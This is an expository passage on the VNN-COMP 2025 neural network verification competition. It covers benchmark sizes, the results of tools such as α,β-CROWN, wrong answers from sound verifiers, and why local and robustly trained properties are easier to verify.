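Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compare seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 additional ones. An instance is a network with one property to check, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. These are four of the regular benchmarks:

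| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |

Verifiers are now expected to check the ACAS Xu properties much faster than in 2017. When Katz and colleagues introduced them that year, checking each one took between a few seconds and several days, and some runs never finished. The competition allows about six hours for all 186.

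The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the regular benchmarks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. α,β-CROWN also scored 1,567 out of 1,600 points. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however many instances it solves, so this score means that α,β-CROWN was best or nearly best on every benchmark, not that it solved 98% of the instances.

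Cersyve, one of the benchmarks that concern control loops, contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. In each task, a network represents a set of states that is supposed to be invariant, and the benchmark combines this network with the plant and the controller into one larger network. The tools then check that the set contains no forbidden state and that the loop can't leave it. A single-pass verifier can therefore prove safety for all time if the training procedure has found a correct invariant.

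Verifiers described as sound still give some wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues counted answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox had 55, as expected of a tool that samples inputs and may report "safe" without a proof. NeuralSAT had five and CORA two. Rounding makes some cases hard to judge, because an input can violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, and the count rose to 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. The organisers would eventually like tools to support every claim of safety with a proof that other software could check.

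### Why the tools often succeed

The size of the input region is probably the most important reason. For image classifiers, verifiers usually check that tiny changes to the pixels of one image don't change the answer. Over such a small region, most ReLUs stay either on or off, so few need splitting. Teuber and colleagues note that tools for these local properties sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, while recent work on properties of the whole input space had reached about 100. Their own 270-ReLU networks were among the largest checked for such global properties.

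The ReluSplitter benchmark gives more direct evidence about unstable units. It takes a network and a property from an earlier competition and rewrites the network so that units that never switched now do. The new network computes exactly the same function, but the property is harder to verify, and the organisers allow three times as long for it.

Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify. The two robot-navigation controllers in the competition for control loops have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The designers trained the standard one on individual states and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach about 6 times faster. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. The exact factors mean little because they come from a single pair of controllers, but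 all three tools did better on the robust one.

Random 3-SAT formulas don't necessarily produce hard verification problems either. The SAT ReLU benchmark converts 100 of them into networks with one hidden layer, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Each formula has at most 100 variables, few enough for ordinary 3-SAT solvers to handle easily. Success on these networks would show that a verifier can handle the conversion from formulas to networks, but not that it can avoid exponential growth in running time on larger formulas.

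Theory explains little of this so far. Korda suggests studying average cases or slightly perturbed ones, since worst-case analysis doesn't explain why the sum-of-squares method works so well. For single-pass checks, however, Soltanalian's theorem rules out a general guarantee based on small random changes to the weights. Any explanation probably has to involve the input region and the effects of training.

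The competition results also depend on how the organisers choose the instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that a simple bound could verify, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample. Other choices make the tasks easier, such as the four-foot starting range for VerticalCAS. The results are good for comparing tools, but they don't measure what share of the controllers engineers build could be verified.
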